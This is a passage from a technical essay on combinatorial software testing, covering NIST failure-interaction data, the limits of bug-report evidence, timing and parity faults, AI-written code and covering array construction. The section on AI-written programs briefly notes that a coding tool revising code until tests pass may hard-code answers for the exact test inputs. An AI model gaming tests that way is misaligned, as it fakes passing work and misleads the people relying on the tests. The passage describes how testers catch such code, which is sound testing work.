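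These counts also depend on who does the counting. *Feature-Interaction Aware Configuration Prioritization for Configurable Code* (2019) classifies 46 of the same 98 bugs as interactions between options, 11 fewer than the 57 that involve several options.

Researchers don't seem to have published a new count of conditions recently. In October 2026, Qin and colleagues still justified their choice of strengths with the NIST studies of 2002 to 2004. They describe failures as generally involving "fewer than 6" parameters, which is slightly stronger than what NIST found, since some Mozilla and Apache failures involved exactly six.

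### What zero cases above six can show

None of these datasets includes a failure that needed seven conditions. Kuhn (2016), in *Combinatorial Methods in Software Testing*, added several datasets to the NIST collection, including one from NeoKylin, a Chinese operating system, and reported that nobody had yet seen a failure involving more than six variables. Code that depends on more than six variables does exist, however. The 2010 tutorial counts 19 such branches among 7,685 in avionics software.

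If the reports are a random sample of all the failures a system can produce, they can be used to estimate an upper limit on the share that need more than six conditions. Suppose that share is p for the NASA system. The probability that 329 randomly chosen reports include no such failure is (1 − p)^329, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.9%. So with 95% confidence, at most about 0.9% of failures need more than six conditions. No failure in the NASA reports needed more than four, so the same limit applies to failures that need five or more. The 109 medical recalls give a weaker limit of 2.7%. Pooling the roughly 1,350 reports from the medical, Mozilla, Apache, NASA, MySQL, insurance and configuration studies would lower the limit to about 0.2%, although this treats very different programs as one population.

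But the reports are not a random sample, because a failure enters a bug database only after someone has triggered it, and failures that need many conditions happen rarely. Kuhn and Reilly themselves noted in 2002 that the reports didn't show how much testing had taken place and that people may have been finding the easier bugs.

The table shows how strong the effect can be if, as before, each input has ten equally likely values, so that each extra condition makes a failure ten times rarer. It gives the probability that at least one failure occurs and so can be reported.

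| Conditions needed | Occurs once in | Seen within 1,000 uses | Seen within 1,000,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 10% | nearly 100% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 1% | nearly 100% |
| 6 | 1 million | 0.1% | 63% |
| 7 | 10 million | 0.01% | 10% |
| 8 | 100 million | 0.001% | 1% |

If a program had equal numbers of faults at every level from one condition to eight, then after a thousand uses about 37% of the observed faults would involve one condition, 73% at most two, 96% at most three and 99.6% at most four. The corresponding figures are 42%, 70%, 89% and 96% for Apache, and 29%, 76%, 95% and 97% for Mozilla. A program in which the interaction rule is false can therefore produce a record very much like NIST's.

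The rule may still hold for Mozilla, which people had used far more than a thousand times. After a million uses, the imaginary program would give 17%, 35%, 52%, 70% and 87% for one to five conditions. No real dataset climbs that slowly, and even the combined Apache and MySQL row reaches 75% by three conditions. So for software in heavy use, the drop in faults from two conditions to five is probably a real feature of the faults. The calculation leaves much more doubt about seven conditions. For eight or more, the bug reports contain almost no information, because such faults would stay hidden whether they were rare or common.

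The assumption of ten equally likely values is crude, and it matters. With on/off settings, eight particular values occur together in one of every 256 random configurations on average. If people chose kernel options at random, faults that need seven or eight options would have surfaced quickly, and a maximum of five in the Variability Bugs Database would be good evidence that such faults hardly exist. But people mostly run the configuration their supplier chose, and some options may be on in only one installation in a hundred, so three such options would be on together in only one in a million if they were set independently.

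The objection does not apply to the planted TCAS faults, because the researchers knew about every one of them, however rarely it would have caused a failure. None needed more than five of the module's 12 inputs, which supports NIST's conclusion. But only 53% needed two conditions or fewer, the lowest share among NIST's six datasets. That fits the idea that ordinary bug reports over-represent easy faults, although it could also result from how the researchers chose the errors.

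Kuhn's slides list the number of users beside each dataset, and the figures are another sign that use affects the record. The share of failures that needed only one condition was 68% in the NASA system (tens of testers), 66% in the medical devices (hundreds of users), 42% in Apache and 29% in Mozilla (tens of millions of users each), and 17% in the network protocols (hundreds of millions). The more people had used the software, the more complicated its reported failures were. Kuhn suggested that finding and repairing the easy faults leaves the harder ones behind. Whatever the cause, a tester who takes a strength from a lightly used system is likely to set it too low for a heavily used one.

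Recent work on bugs that escape testing supports the same worry. In *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?*, Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) collected about 193,000 defects from open-source projects but could confirm only about 7,100 as having surfaced after release. They argue that research relies on datasets full of easily detected pre-release bugs, which introduces a "survivorship bias" because people then design testing tools around the faults that tools already catch. They compared 7,128 pre-release defects with the same number of post-release defects and found that the post-release ones were concentrated in older, frequently modified code and typically took longer to fix. They measured the code and its history but did not count triggering conditions, so their data don't show whether escaped faults have higher FTFI numbers.

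### NIST's advice, and what each step costs

NIST researchers have never claimed that a failure cannot involve more than six factors. In 2008, NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* called the data "certainly not conclusive", and Kuhn asked for more empirical work in his slides. The current page, NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, recommends testing all 4-way to 6-way combinations for very strong assurance, but warns that there is no guarantee of finding every defect. NIST says the choice of strength depends on the assurance required. It reports, "We have not seen more than six factors involved in a failure", and infers that faults needing seven or more "appear to be extremely rare".

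That inference is sound for failures that people run into by accident. If nobody among tens of millions of users has reported a seven-condition failure, a given user is unlikely to meet one soon. For the reasons just given, the inference is weaker as a claim about the faults in the code. It is weaker still when an attacker is trying rare combinations on purpose, because the attacker may soon find a fault that ordinary use would trigger once in 100 million runs. NIST also relies on experiments in which covering arrays found everything that exhaustive tests found. The exhaustive tests ran every combination, so these experiments don't depend on users reporting failures.

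In 2002 Kuhn and Reilly thought a strength between 3 and 6 would be appropriate, depending on how dependable the software had to be. In 2004 Kuhn and his colleagues raised the lower end to 4. The combined Apache and MySQL figures support this change, since testing at strength 3 is certain to trigger only 75% of those failures, while testing at strength 4 is certain to trigger 97%.

Each increase in strength requires many more tests. In Kuhn's example, an Android phone has nine settings, such as keyboard type and screen orientation, with 172,800 possible configurations. The number of tests for each strength is below, next to the share of failures that an array of that strength would be certain to trigger if the phone's faults resembled Apache's or those planted in TCAS.

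| Strength | Tests for the phone | If faults are like Apache's | If faults are like those in TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29 | 70% | 53% |
| 3 | 137 | 89% | 74% |
| 4 | 625 | 96% | 89% |
| 5 | 2,532 | 96% | 100% |
| 6 | 9,168 | 100% | 100% |

Going from pairs to triples adds 108 tests and gains about 20 percentage points in either column, which is worthwhile for nearly any product. Going from 4 to 5 gains nothing if the faults are like Apache's and 11 points if they are like those in TCAS, and the tester can't know which they resemble. The last 6,636 tests matter only for failures like the handful of Apache reports that may have been miscounted. They may still be worth running if a machine can run them overnight and check the results automatically, but if a person has to check each one, improving the input model would probably find more faults for the same effort.

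A tester can use different strengths within one test set. The researchers who tested the Remote Agent proposed covering all combinations of up to some small number of inputs, then adding tests for selected larger combinations. ACTS supports this by letting the tester set a higher strength for some groups of parameters. If the infusion pump model had grown to 30 parameters, a tester could cover every combination of flow, power, battery age and recent history, because they all affect the motor, and cover the alarm tones and screen languages only in pairs.

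## Judging whether that record applies to a new program, including one written by AI

The failure records behind the interaction rule come from software that people wrote. A tester with a new program usually has no failure record for it and must decide whether the old ones are a fair guide. This is hard to judge by the type of product, since a new web server may share little with Apache beyond its purpose. A tester who knows why failures usually depend on so few conditions can check whether the same cause is present in the new program.

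### Branches as a possible cause

An "if" statement runs a piece of code only when an expression is true, and a "while" statement repeats code for as long as its expression is true. The expression may test one variable, such as whether the pressure is below 10, or several at once. A fault in the code that an if statement controls can cause a failure only when the expression is true, so an expression that requires three conditions at once gives the fault an FTFI number of at least 3.

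Kuhn compared the number of variables in each of 7,685 branch expressions from avionics software with the number of conditions that triggered reported failures. He concluded that in untested software, the number of conditions needed to trigger a fault seems to follow a similar distribution to the number of variables in a branch. Testing and use then reduce the share of faults triggered by one or two conditions, because people find those first.

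*Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing* (Kacker and Kuhn, 2016) turns this idea into a model with two assumptions, one about how many conditions the branches contain and one about what share of the t-way combinations testing has reached.

A simplified example shows how the two assumptions work together. Suppose a new program has 100 faults, of which 60 need one condition, 25 need two, 10 need three and 5 need four. *Estimating Fault Detection Effectiveness* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2014) uses these shares to illustrate what past experience might suggest. Suppose also, as before, that every parameter has ten equally likely values, so a random test triggers a fault that needs t conditions with probability 1/10^t. The probability that the fault is still undiscovered after N tests is (1 − 1/10^t)^N. If the testers repair every fault they find, the program changes as follows.

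| Random tests run | Faults left | Need 1 condition | Need 2 or fewer | Need 3 or fewer | Need 4 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60% | 85% | 95% | 100% |
| 10 | 58 | 36% | 75% | 91% | 100% |
| 20 | 43 | 17% | 65% | 88% | 100% |
| 100 | 23 | 0% | 40% | 79% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0% | 0% | 45% | 100% |

The first ten tests find 39 of the 60 one-condition faults but only about two of the 25 two-condition faults. After a thousand tests only eight faults remain, but an array of strength 2 is not certain to trigger any of them.

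For faults that a single test rarely triggers, the formula is close to e^(−N/10^t), the kind of exponential curve that reliability engineers have long used to describe how failures become rarer with testing and repair. The example has a separate curve for each number of conditions, t, and each extra condition makes the decline ten times slower. Kacker and Kuhn likewise found that their model reproduces the basic exponential reliability model as a special case at each level.

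The table is consistent with Kuhn's suggestion that repairs to heavily used software leave behind the faults that are harder to trigger. Bug reports would show a weaker shift toward those faults than the table does, because users first run into the remaining faults that are easiest to trigger.

### How much the model explains

Kacker and Kuhn report that their model closely reproduces the data on real faults, but this kind of agreement is easy to get. In the simplified version, the program after 20 tests has cumulative shares of 17%, 65%, 88% and 100%, while the network protocols have 17%, 62%, 87% and 98%. Twenty random tests don't amount to years of use on the internet, and the match appears only because 20 is the number that produces it. When a modeller can choose both the starting shares and the amount of testing, many falling curves will fit. It would be more convincing to count the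 branches in one program, record how much testing it gets, predict the failures, and compare the prediction with that program's own bug reports. Kuhn's comparison instead takes the branches from avionics software and most of the failures from other kinds of program.

Avionics software is also unusual because regulators expect the most critical flight software to undergo modified condition/decision coverage testing. *Combinatorial Methods for Testing and Analysis of Critical Software and Security Systems* (Kuhn, Simos and Kacker, 2019) defines this as showing that each condition in a decision independently affects the outcome. Programmers who expect this testing have a good reason to keep their expressions short. Only 0.25% of the expressions had more than six variables, and a program whose developers never faced this requirement could easily have a larger share.

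The count also treats variables inside the program as if they were inputs. Suppose the infusion pump's software contains the test "if the dose is above the limit", and calculates the dose from the patient's weight, the drug's concentration, the flow and the time elapsed. The dose counts as one variable, but a tester who controls only the inputs may have to combine particular values of all four to make it too high. Kuhn lists this problem among the cautions in his slides as "value propagation".

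Whether a branch joins its conditions with "and" or "or" also matters, even though three conditions count as three variables either way. A branch that runs only when the battery is low, the flow is high, and the library is old needs all three conditions. If "or" joins them, any one is enough, and only the code that runs when all three are false needs three conditions.

Some faults don't correspond to any branch in the code. A programmer who forgets that some years have 366 days leaves out the if statement that would handle them, so a count of the existing branches misses it. Kuhn and colleagues also describe a security flaw in a find-and-replace function, which fails when the search text and the replacement text are each one character long. The program then writes one position past the end of its reserved memory (an "off by one overflow"). Two conditions trigger the flaw, but a programmer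 can make this mistake without writing any expression that mentions the two lengths.

In configurable software, a fault that looks simple can depend on several conditions. Developers often mark a piece of code so that it goes into the product only when the customer has selected certain features. The rule for including it is called its presence condition. *T-Wise Presence Condition Coverage and Sampling for Configurable Systems* (2022) gives an example of a fault that appears to involve two features but depends on four. This can happen when two pieces of code clash and each has a presence condition with two features. The paper also describes an opposite problem with ordinary t-way testing, which uses tests on combinations of unrelated features. Looking at presence conditions could help with both problems, but it requires the source code.

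These omissions all concern how many conditions a fault needs. A covering array often finds faults that need more conditions than its strength, because each test also contains larger combinations. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei described a test program with planted faults that needed up to nine conditions, and one test set of strength 5 found them all. They warned that the result for any test set depends on the number of values per parameter and on the distribution of faults, "which is not known". A random test has one chance in 512 of triggering a fault that needs nine particular on/off settings, but only one in a billion if each setting has ten possible values.

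Some of the better evidence for the interaction rule comes from errors planted in the TCAS aircraft module. This evidence is limited because the figures record which strength of array found each error, not how many conditions were needed to trigger it. An array of strength 5 found them all, but some may have needed more than five conditions and been found by luck.

### Faults that need every input

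The clearest exception to the interaction rule is a program that works like a combination lock. Suppose a device has a hidden maintenance mode that opens only when the user enters a four-digit code, and opening it counts as the failure. All four digits must be right, so the FTFI number is 4. A longer code has a higher FTFI number, and whoever writes the program can make the code any length.

An array of strength 3 will probably miss the code to such a lock. The tester can build one from all the codes whose digits add up to a multiple of ten. Any three digits determine the fourth, so this gives 1,000 codes that include every combination of any three digits. The chance that the right code is among them is one in ten, the same as for 1,000 different codes picked at random. An array of strength 4 contains all 10,000 codes. A larger example in the 2019 slides has 34 on/off switches, for which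 85 tests cover every combination of settings for any four switches. If a failure needed one exact setting of all 34, those 85 tests would have about five chances in a billion of including it.

Real programs contain many locks, such as passwords, activation keys, the fixed sequences of bytes at the start of many file types, and back doors that dishonest programmers leave for later use. Programmers add these deliberately, while the failure records behind the interaction rule describe mostly accidental faults, so we can't use those records to tell how many conditions an intentional fault will need. A tester who knows the secret code can add a parameter with the values "right code" and "wrong code", which reduces the FTFI number to 1, but can't do this if the code is hidden from them.

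A parity check, the other standard example, tests whether the number of "on" settings is odd or even, so changing any single setting changes the result. Take the application from the first section, which ran on Intel or AMD, IPv4 or IPv6, and Windows or Linux. Suppose it fails whenever the configuration includes an odd number of the options AMD, IPv6 and Linux. The first test in the pairwise table had none of these options and the other three had two each, so all four pass. The application fails on the other four of the eight possible configurations. Four configurations chosen at random, with repeats allowed, would expose the fault 15 times out of 16.

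The same construction works for any number of on/off settings. Suppose a program has ten settings and fails whenever an odd number of them are on. The 512 configurations with an even number on contain every combination of values for any nine settings, so an array of strength 9 could pass even though half of all configurations fail. This is extremely unlikely, because small arrays usually contain both odd and even rows. A fault with a high FTFI number can be very easy to find even when it is hard to guarantee finding it, because the FTFI number doesn't measure how often the failure occurs.

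Parity matters wherever two reversals cancel out. A robot's wheel may turn backwards because someone has swapped the motor's wires, the motor is mounted facing the other way, or the gearbox has an extra gear. If the software corrects for none of these, the wheel turns the wrong way when one or all three are present. Sign errors in a multiplication cancel in the same way.

### Code behind many checks

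Ordinary programs, like locks and parity checks, often require many conditions to hold before a piece of code runs. An online shop may check that the customer has logged in, that the account is active, that the address is complete and that the item is in stock, stopping at the first check that fails. If there are eight such checks and a fault comes after the last one, all eight must succeed before the fault can cause a failure. A tester who counted the variables in each expression would find one variable in each of the eight and could conclude that a single condition is enough to trigger the fault.

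Bug reports probably understate the length of such chains. A customer who reports that the shop charged twice for a gift card does not mention being logged in with an active account, and the analyst who reads the report counts only what was unusual. This undercount does no harm if the tester's ordinary values already satisfy the checks. But in a covering array "logged in" and "not logged in" appear about equally often, and with eight such parameters a row has only one chance in 256 of passing every check. If the rows behaved like random ones, 85 tests would have about a 28% chance of reaching the code behind the checks even once. The tester can avoid this by fixing the eight parameters at their passing values in most tests and combining the others. A tester who can't see the code must first work out what the checks are.

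### Failures that depend on order and timing

The Mars Pathfinder spacecraft landed in July 1997 and began collecting data, but its computer soon began restarting at unpredictable times. *Advanced Combinatorial Test Methods for System Reliability* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) mentions this as a famous case of a bug caused by a highly unusual combination of conditions.

The computer ran several tasks and gave each a priority. A low-priority task that gathered weather data locked a shared data channel while using it, so the high-priority task that managed the channel had to wait, normally for a short time. Sometimes a medium-priority communications task became ready during that wait. It outranked the weather task, so it took over the processor and kept the weather task from finishing and releasing the lock. The high-priority task was then waiting for a less important one, which engineers call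 a priority inversion. A safety timer checked whether the high-priority task had finished its work and restarted the computer if it had not. Engineers fixed the problem by letting the weather task borrow the higher priority while it held the lock.

The fault occurred when the weather task had the lock, the high-priority task needed it, and the communications task started at that moment and ran for long enough. These are only a few conditions, so in that sense the fault fits the interaction rule. But a covering array combines settings, and each of these conditions is an event at a particular time. If the weather task held the lock for one millisecond in every second, a communications task that started at random would start while the lock was held about once in a thousand times, whatever the settings were.

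The order of events causes a similar difficulty. The insurance failure needed five steps in a fixed order, and although the sequence was unusual, every setting was ordinary. Testers can build arrays that cover sequences of events, but they must first know that order matters and which events to include. Some failures depend on how long the program has been running. A clock that counts milliseconds in a 32-bit number runs out after 49.7 days, and an overnight test will reach that point only if the tester can set the clock forward.

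Control software for trains combines several of these problems. *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) tested such software, and its results didn't match the earlier records. The study suggests that faults may involve more conditions than researchers had thought and that testing every combination of four conditions might not give reasonable assurance, though it calls the evidence "not conclusive".

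The result could also be explained by the values and timing used in the tests. The study notes that the behaviour of these programs depends on choosing the right continuous values and on timing, as well as on which parameters the tests combine. A fault that needs only two conditions can escape every test of strength 4 if one of the conditions is a speed between two of the tester's values, or a signal that must last for three seconds. To the tester, this looks the same as a fault that needs seven conditions, but a stronger array would help only with the seven-condition fault. The study proposes including system state and timing in the tests. It cites earlier work by Bergström and colleagues, who found that adding timing to tests that change one parameter at a time ran more of the code and detected more faults.

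### Programs written by AI

A language model that writes an ordinary program produces if and while statements like those a person writes. If branches cause the pattern in the failure records, a tester can check for the cause directly with a short script that lists the expression in every branch and counts the variables in each. Nobody needs to understand the program to do this, so the method suits code that no person has read closely. A tester who is not allowed to see the source could ask the supplier for the counts, which reveal very little about how the program works.

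A more useful count than Kuhn's would add up the conditions checked on the way to each piece of code, so that eight checks in a row count as eight. It would also trace each variable back to the inputs that determine it, to catch cases like the dose in the infusion pump. Software tools can do both, but tracing becomes unreliable in large programs.

The tester could then compare the result with the avionics figures, counting expressions the same way in both. If a new program with 1,000 expressions resembled the avionics software, about two or three of them would have more than six variables. Ten or more would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand, and would be a reason to use a higher strength, or at least to direct extra tests at those expressions.

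General measures of complexity are less useful here. Cyclomatic complexity, a common measure, counts the decision points in a piece of code, so ten if statements in a row get the same score as ten nested inside one another. But reaching the code inside any one of the statements in a row takes one condition, while reaching the innermost nested code takes ten. Finding that AI-written code scores higher or lower therefore wouldn't show whether its faults need more conditions to trigger. Sorting bugs into types such as logic errors, calculation errors and missing input checks doesn't show this either, because a bug of any type can need one condition or five.

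Similar branches don't guarantee similar faults. Kuhn's explanation works if mistakes are about equally likely behind every branch, and that may not hold for a language model. Common situations appear many times in a model's training data, so it may handle them reliably while mishandling rare combinations. Suppose a model wrote the program from the earlier example, which had 100 faults, but avoided nine out of ten of the one-condition faults and half of the two-condition faults. About 34 faults would remain, including all 15 that need three or four conditions. An array of strength 2 would be certain to trigger only 55% of the remaining faults, compared with 85% for the original program. The tester would see far fewer failures and might well conclude that a lower strength was enough, when the remaining faults need a higher one.

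Testing during development has the same effect. AI coding tools often write tests, run them, and revise the program until the tests pass. By the time a person tests the program, it resembles one of the lower rows of the earlier table, with most of the simple faults already gone. The number of tests the tool ran matters less than which combinations they contained, because a thousand tests that keep most parameters at their usual values may leave many two-condition faults in place. If the tool keeps its tests, the tester can measure which pairs and triples they included and concentrate on the ones they missed.

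A program revised until it passes a fixed set of tests may also contain a branch that recognises the exact inputs from those tests and returns the expected answers without computing them. Covering arrays catch this fault easily, because the program fails on almost all other inputs. The tester only needs to choose inputs that the coding tool has not seen.

The most direct check is to measure FTFI numbers in AI-written programs. A researcher would collect failing inputs and reset the parameters in each to ordinary values, one at a time, to see which ones the failure needs. This avoids relying on an analyst's reading of a bug report. The failures would have to come from planned tests, because users report the easy ones first. If none of 300 such failures needed more than six conditions, the upper limit on the share that do would be about 1%, as for the NASA system. But this limit would apply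 only to the language model and the kind of program in the sample. Developers replace language models every few months, much faster than people change how they program, so a measurement made on one model's programs may not hold for the next.

### Hardware designed by an optimisation program

Some AI-designed hardware also has branches. Engineers describe most digital chips in a language that has if statements. When a language model writes that description, the tester can count its conditions as in any other program.

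The rule fits digital arithmetic less well, however. Adding two 32-bit numbers sometimes produces a carry that travels through every position, as in decimal when 999 + 1 becomes 1000. Suppose an adder fails only when the carry travels the whole way. If each bit is a parameter, the failure depends on all 64 bits, and a random pair of numbers triggers it about once in 8.6 billion additions. If the parameters are instead the two numbers, and the values tested for each include 1 and the largest possible number, the FTFI number is 2 and a pairwise array finds the fault. A tester who always includes the extreme values would catch it without knowing about carries.

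Inverse design leaves nothing to count. An engineer specifies what a component should do, such as pass some radio frequencies and block others, and an optimisation program searches for a layout that does it. The program may divide a chip's surface into thousands of small squares and choose which ones hold metal, simulating and adjusting the layout until it performs well enough. The finished pattern can look like random blots, and an engineer may be unable to say what any part of it is for.

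The tradition of designed experiments, which covering arrays come from, suits an object like a radio component better than software testing does. The component gives a measurement, so the tester can see it getting close to failure. Kuhn, Simos and Kacker note that traditional experiments have few parameters and a continuous result, which interactions typically raise or lower, while software has many parameters, a pass-or-fail result, and interactions that change the path the program takes.

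A component might have to keep its output above 80% of normal strength, while eight conditions, such as heat and a low supply voltage, each lower it by 2.7 percentage points. With any seven of them, the output is 81.1% and the component passes. With all eight, it is 78.4% and the component fails. The FTFI number is 8, higher than any in NIST's records, but the fault is easy to find. A tester can measure the effect of each condition alone in eight tests, see that the losses add up to more than 20 points, and confirm the failure with one test that combines all eight. Testers need covering arrays because software doesn't generally behave this way.

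The method depends on each condition having a steady effect in one direction, and inverse-designed components often don't behave that way. Many of them work by making waves reinforce or cancel each other, and a small change in frequency or temperature can turn one into the other. Suppose a component must work over a band 4 gigahertz wide, and its output collapses in a gap of 0.05 gigahertz somewhere in that band. Five evenly spaced test frequencies have about a 1 in 16 chance of hitting the gap. Although a single condition triggers the fault, a tester needs about 80 frequencies to be sure of finding it, and heat may move the gap. For such a component, testing many values of each parameter is likely to be worth more than testing at a high strength.

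Engineers who design circuits by hand usually build them from separate blocks and try to keep the blocks from disturbing one another, partly so they can test each one alone. This limits how many conditions can act together, as short expressions do in a program. An optimisation program that scores layouts only on performance does not favour separate blocks, so any part of the pattern may affect any other. The pattern may also depend on things outside it, such as the plastic package or a nearby metal screw, whether or not the simulation included them. The engineer who drew a conventional circuit can usually say which outside factors belong in the input model.

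## Building the set of tests

Once the tester has an input model and a strength, a program can build the tests. The tests come with an exact guarantee, which is easiest to see in a table small enough to check by hand.

### Nine tests for the pump

Mathematicians write a covering array as CA(N; t, k, v), where N is the number of tests, t the strength, k the number of parameters and v the number of values each parameter can take. Any t columns must contain every combination of their values at least once. Sarkar and Colbourn (2016), in *Upper bounds on the size of covering arrays*, write CAN(t, k, v) for the smallest N for which such an array exists.

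The infusion pump has four parameters with three values each, and nine tests are enough for strength 2. This is a CA(9; 2, 4, 3):

| Test | Flow | Power | Alarm | Drug library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | mains | off | none |
| 2 | low | battery | quiet | current |
| 3 | low | low battery | loud | old |
| 4 | medium | mains | quiet | old |
| 5 | medium | battery | loud | none |
| 6 | medium | low battery | off | current |
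| 7 | high | mains | loud | current |
| 8 | high | battery | off | old |
| 9 | high | low battery | quiet | none |

A loud alarm occurs with an old library in test 3, with no library in test 5 and with the current library in test 7. Every other pair of values also occurs exactly once. The pump has 54 pairs of values and each test contains six, so nine tests can cover them all only if no pair repeats.

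Fault A occurs when flow is high and the battery is low, so test 9, the only test with both, triggers it. Fault B occurs only if the library is also old. Test 9 has no library, so the array misses fault B. Any three of the pump's parameters have 27 combinations of values. The nine tests cover exactly nine of them, because no two tests have more than one value in common.

Whether the array triggers fault B depends on an arbitrary choice. If the tester swaps "none" and "old" throughout the last column, the array still covers every pair, but test 9 now has an old library and triggers the fault. Test 9 can have only one of the three library values, so a tester who assigns the values at random has a one in three chance of triggering fault B, or any other given three-way fault.

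To be certain of triggering fault B, the tester needs an array of strength 3, which takes 27 tests. One way to build it is to number each parameter's values 0, 1 and 2, list all 27 combinations of flow, power and alarm, and for each one choose the library value that makes the four numbers add up to a multiple of three. Any three of the numbers then determine the fourth, so any three columns contain all 27 combinations.

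### How the number of tests grows

An array of strength t needs at least v^t tests, because any t columns have v^t combinations and each test contains only one of them. The pump's arrays of 9 and 27 tests meet this limit exactly, but larger arrays usually cannot. Suppose the tester adds the pump's recent history as a fifth parameter, with three values. The values in the new column divide the tests into groups, and each group must contain every value of every earlier parameter. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019) uses this fact in classifying small arrays by adding one column at a time, and the same fact settles the pump's case.

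With nine tests, each of the three history values would appear in exactly three tests, and no two of those three could share any other value. But any two of the nine tests already share exactly one value. Tests 1 and 2 both have low flow, for example, and tests 1 and 9 both have no library. So history can't be added as a fifth column, and the tester needs at least ten tests.

After that, the number of tests grows slowly as parameters are added. The clearest case is pairwise testing of on/off parameters, for which Katona, and independently Kleitman and Spencer, worked out the exact limit in 1973. N tests can cover at most as many parameters as there are ways to choose N/2 items (rounded up) from N − 1.

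| Tests | Most on/off parameters for which they cover every pair |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 |
| 8 | 35 |
| 10 | 126 |
| 12 | 462 |
| 16 | 6,435 |

Sixteen tests would therefore cover every pair of settings for the Linux kernel's 3,500 to 5,500 options if users could set each option freely, but they can't. Sarkar and Colbourn wrote in 2016 that nobody had found an equally exact formula for any other strength or number of values.

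For any fixed interaction strength, the number of tests grows with the logarithm of the number of parameters. It cannot grow more slowly, because each column lists one parameter's values across all the tests, and no two columns may be identical. If two columns were the same, no test would give those two parameters different values. With N tests and v values per parameter, there are only v^N different columns, so N must be at least the logarithm to the base v of k, the number of parameters.

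It need not grow faster either, and the reason is an argument about random tests. Suppose someone fills in N tests by picking every value at random. A given combination of t values appears in one test with probability 1/v^t, so all N tests miss it with probability (1 − 1/v^t)^N. The number of combinations to cover is C(k, t) × v^t, where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t of the k parameters. The average number of missing combinations is therefore

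C(k, t) × v^t × (1 − 1/v^t)^N.

If random sets of N tests miss fewer than one combination on average, some set of N tests must miss none, because the number missed is a whole number. For combinations of t parameters with v values each, every additional v^t tests divide the average by about 2.7, so it falls below 1 when N is roughly v^t times the natural logarithm of the number of combinations. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the combinations by about 2^t but adds only about 0.7 × t × v^t tests, or about 12 tests for pairs of three-valued parameters.

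The argument shows that a small array exists, but it usually gives more tests than are needed. For the pump it gives 34 tests, but nine are enough. Sarkar and Colbourn improve the argument by stopping the random stage early and then adding one test for each combination still missing. In their example, 54 parameters with three values each at strength 6 make about 18.8 billion combinations. The simple argument guarantees an array of 17,236 tests. With 12,402 random tests and 760 additions, the guarantee falls to 13,162 tests, compared with 17,197 in the smallest array anyone had built at the time.

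### The device with 20 inputs

The earlier device with 20 inputs and ten values for each has about 48 million combinations at strength 4. Covering them takes at least 10,000 tests, and Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo estimated in 2004 that about 20,000 would be enough. The random argument guarantees that about 177,000 tests are enough, and the improved version lowers that number to about 95,000.

The 2004 estimate looks too low for the tools testers use. In a 2008 article, Kuhn and colleagues reported that IPOG, the algorithm in NIST's ACTS program, needed 3,019 tests at strength 4 for 20 parameters with five values each. By the rule that size is proportional to v^t log n, going from five values to ten multiplies this by 2^4 = 16, to about 48,000 tests.

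The rule is only approximate, so the figure could be off by several thousand. Kuhn and colleagues found that going from 20 to 30 five-valued parameters raised the number of tests by 24%, to 3,749, while the rule predicts about 14%. Even so, a tester who had planned for 20,000 tests could easily get more than twice as many from the tool.

The same article gives 444 tests for the 20 five-valued parameters at strength 3. A tester who can run a few hundred tests could therefore cover every triple of values if each input is limited to five values, but not if each keeps all ten, because strength 3 then needs at least 1,000 tests.

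### Adding one parameter at a time

*IPOG* (Lei, Kacker and colleagues, 2007) extends an earlier algorithm from pairs of parameters to combinations of t parameters. The extended algorithm, in-parameter-order-general, starts with t parameters and lists all combinations of their values, then adds the remaining parameters one at a time. For each new parameter, it first adds a value to every existing test (horizontal growth), then adds tests for any combinations still missing (vertical growth).

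Their example has strength 3 and four parameters. P1, P2 and P3 have the values 0 and 1, and P4 has the values 0, 1 and 2. The program begins with the eight combinations of P1, P2 and P3. To add P4, it must cover every combination of values of P4 and any two of the other parameters. There are three such pairs, and each gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations, for a total of 36.

The program goes through the eight tests in order and, in each one, gives P4 the value that covers the most combinations not yet covered. It then adds tests 9 to 14.

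| Test | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 13 | any | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
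| 14 | any | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The first eight tests cover 24 of the 36 combinations. One of the missing twelve is P1 = 1, P2 = 0, P4 = 0. No existing test can include it, so the program adds test 9 with these values and leaves P3 blank. Another missing combination, P2 = 0, P3 = 1, P4 = 0, fits into test 9 if P3 becomes 1. The program continues until the tests cover all 36 combinations. When it finishes, tests 13 and 14 each still have a blank, which the tester can fill with either value.

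Fourteen tests are two more than necessary. P4 and any two of the other parameters have 12 combinations of values, so an array needs at least 12 tests. An array with exactly 12 gives P4 the value 0 in tests 1, 4, 6 and 7 and the value 1 in tests 2, 3, 5 and 8. Four more tests with P4 = 2 cover the remaining twelve combinations.

The program missed this array at test 3, where the values 1 and 2 each covered three new combinations. It chose 2 and had no way to determine at that point that 1 would lead to a smaller array. Algorithms that take the best immediate step and never go back are called greedy, and most practical tools use them.

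The method's main drawback is its memory use. When IPOG adds the last input of the 20-input device at strength 4, it has to track C(19, 3) × 10,000 = 9.69 million combinations. A program that considered all the inputs at once would have to store 48 million.

### Tools, and arrays that are provably the smallest

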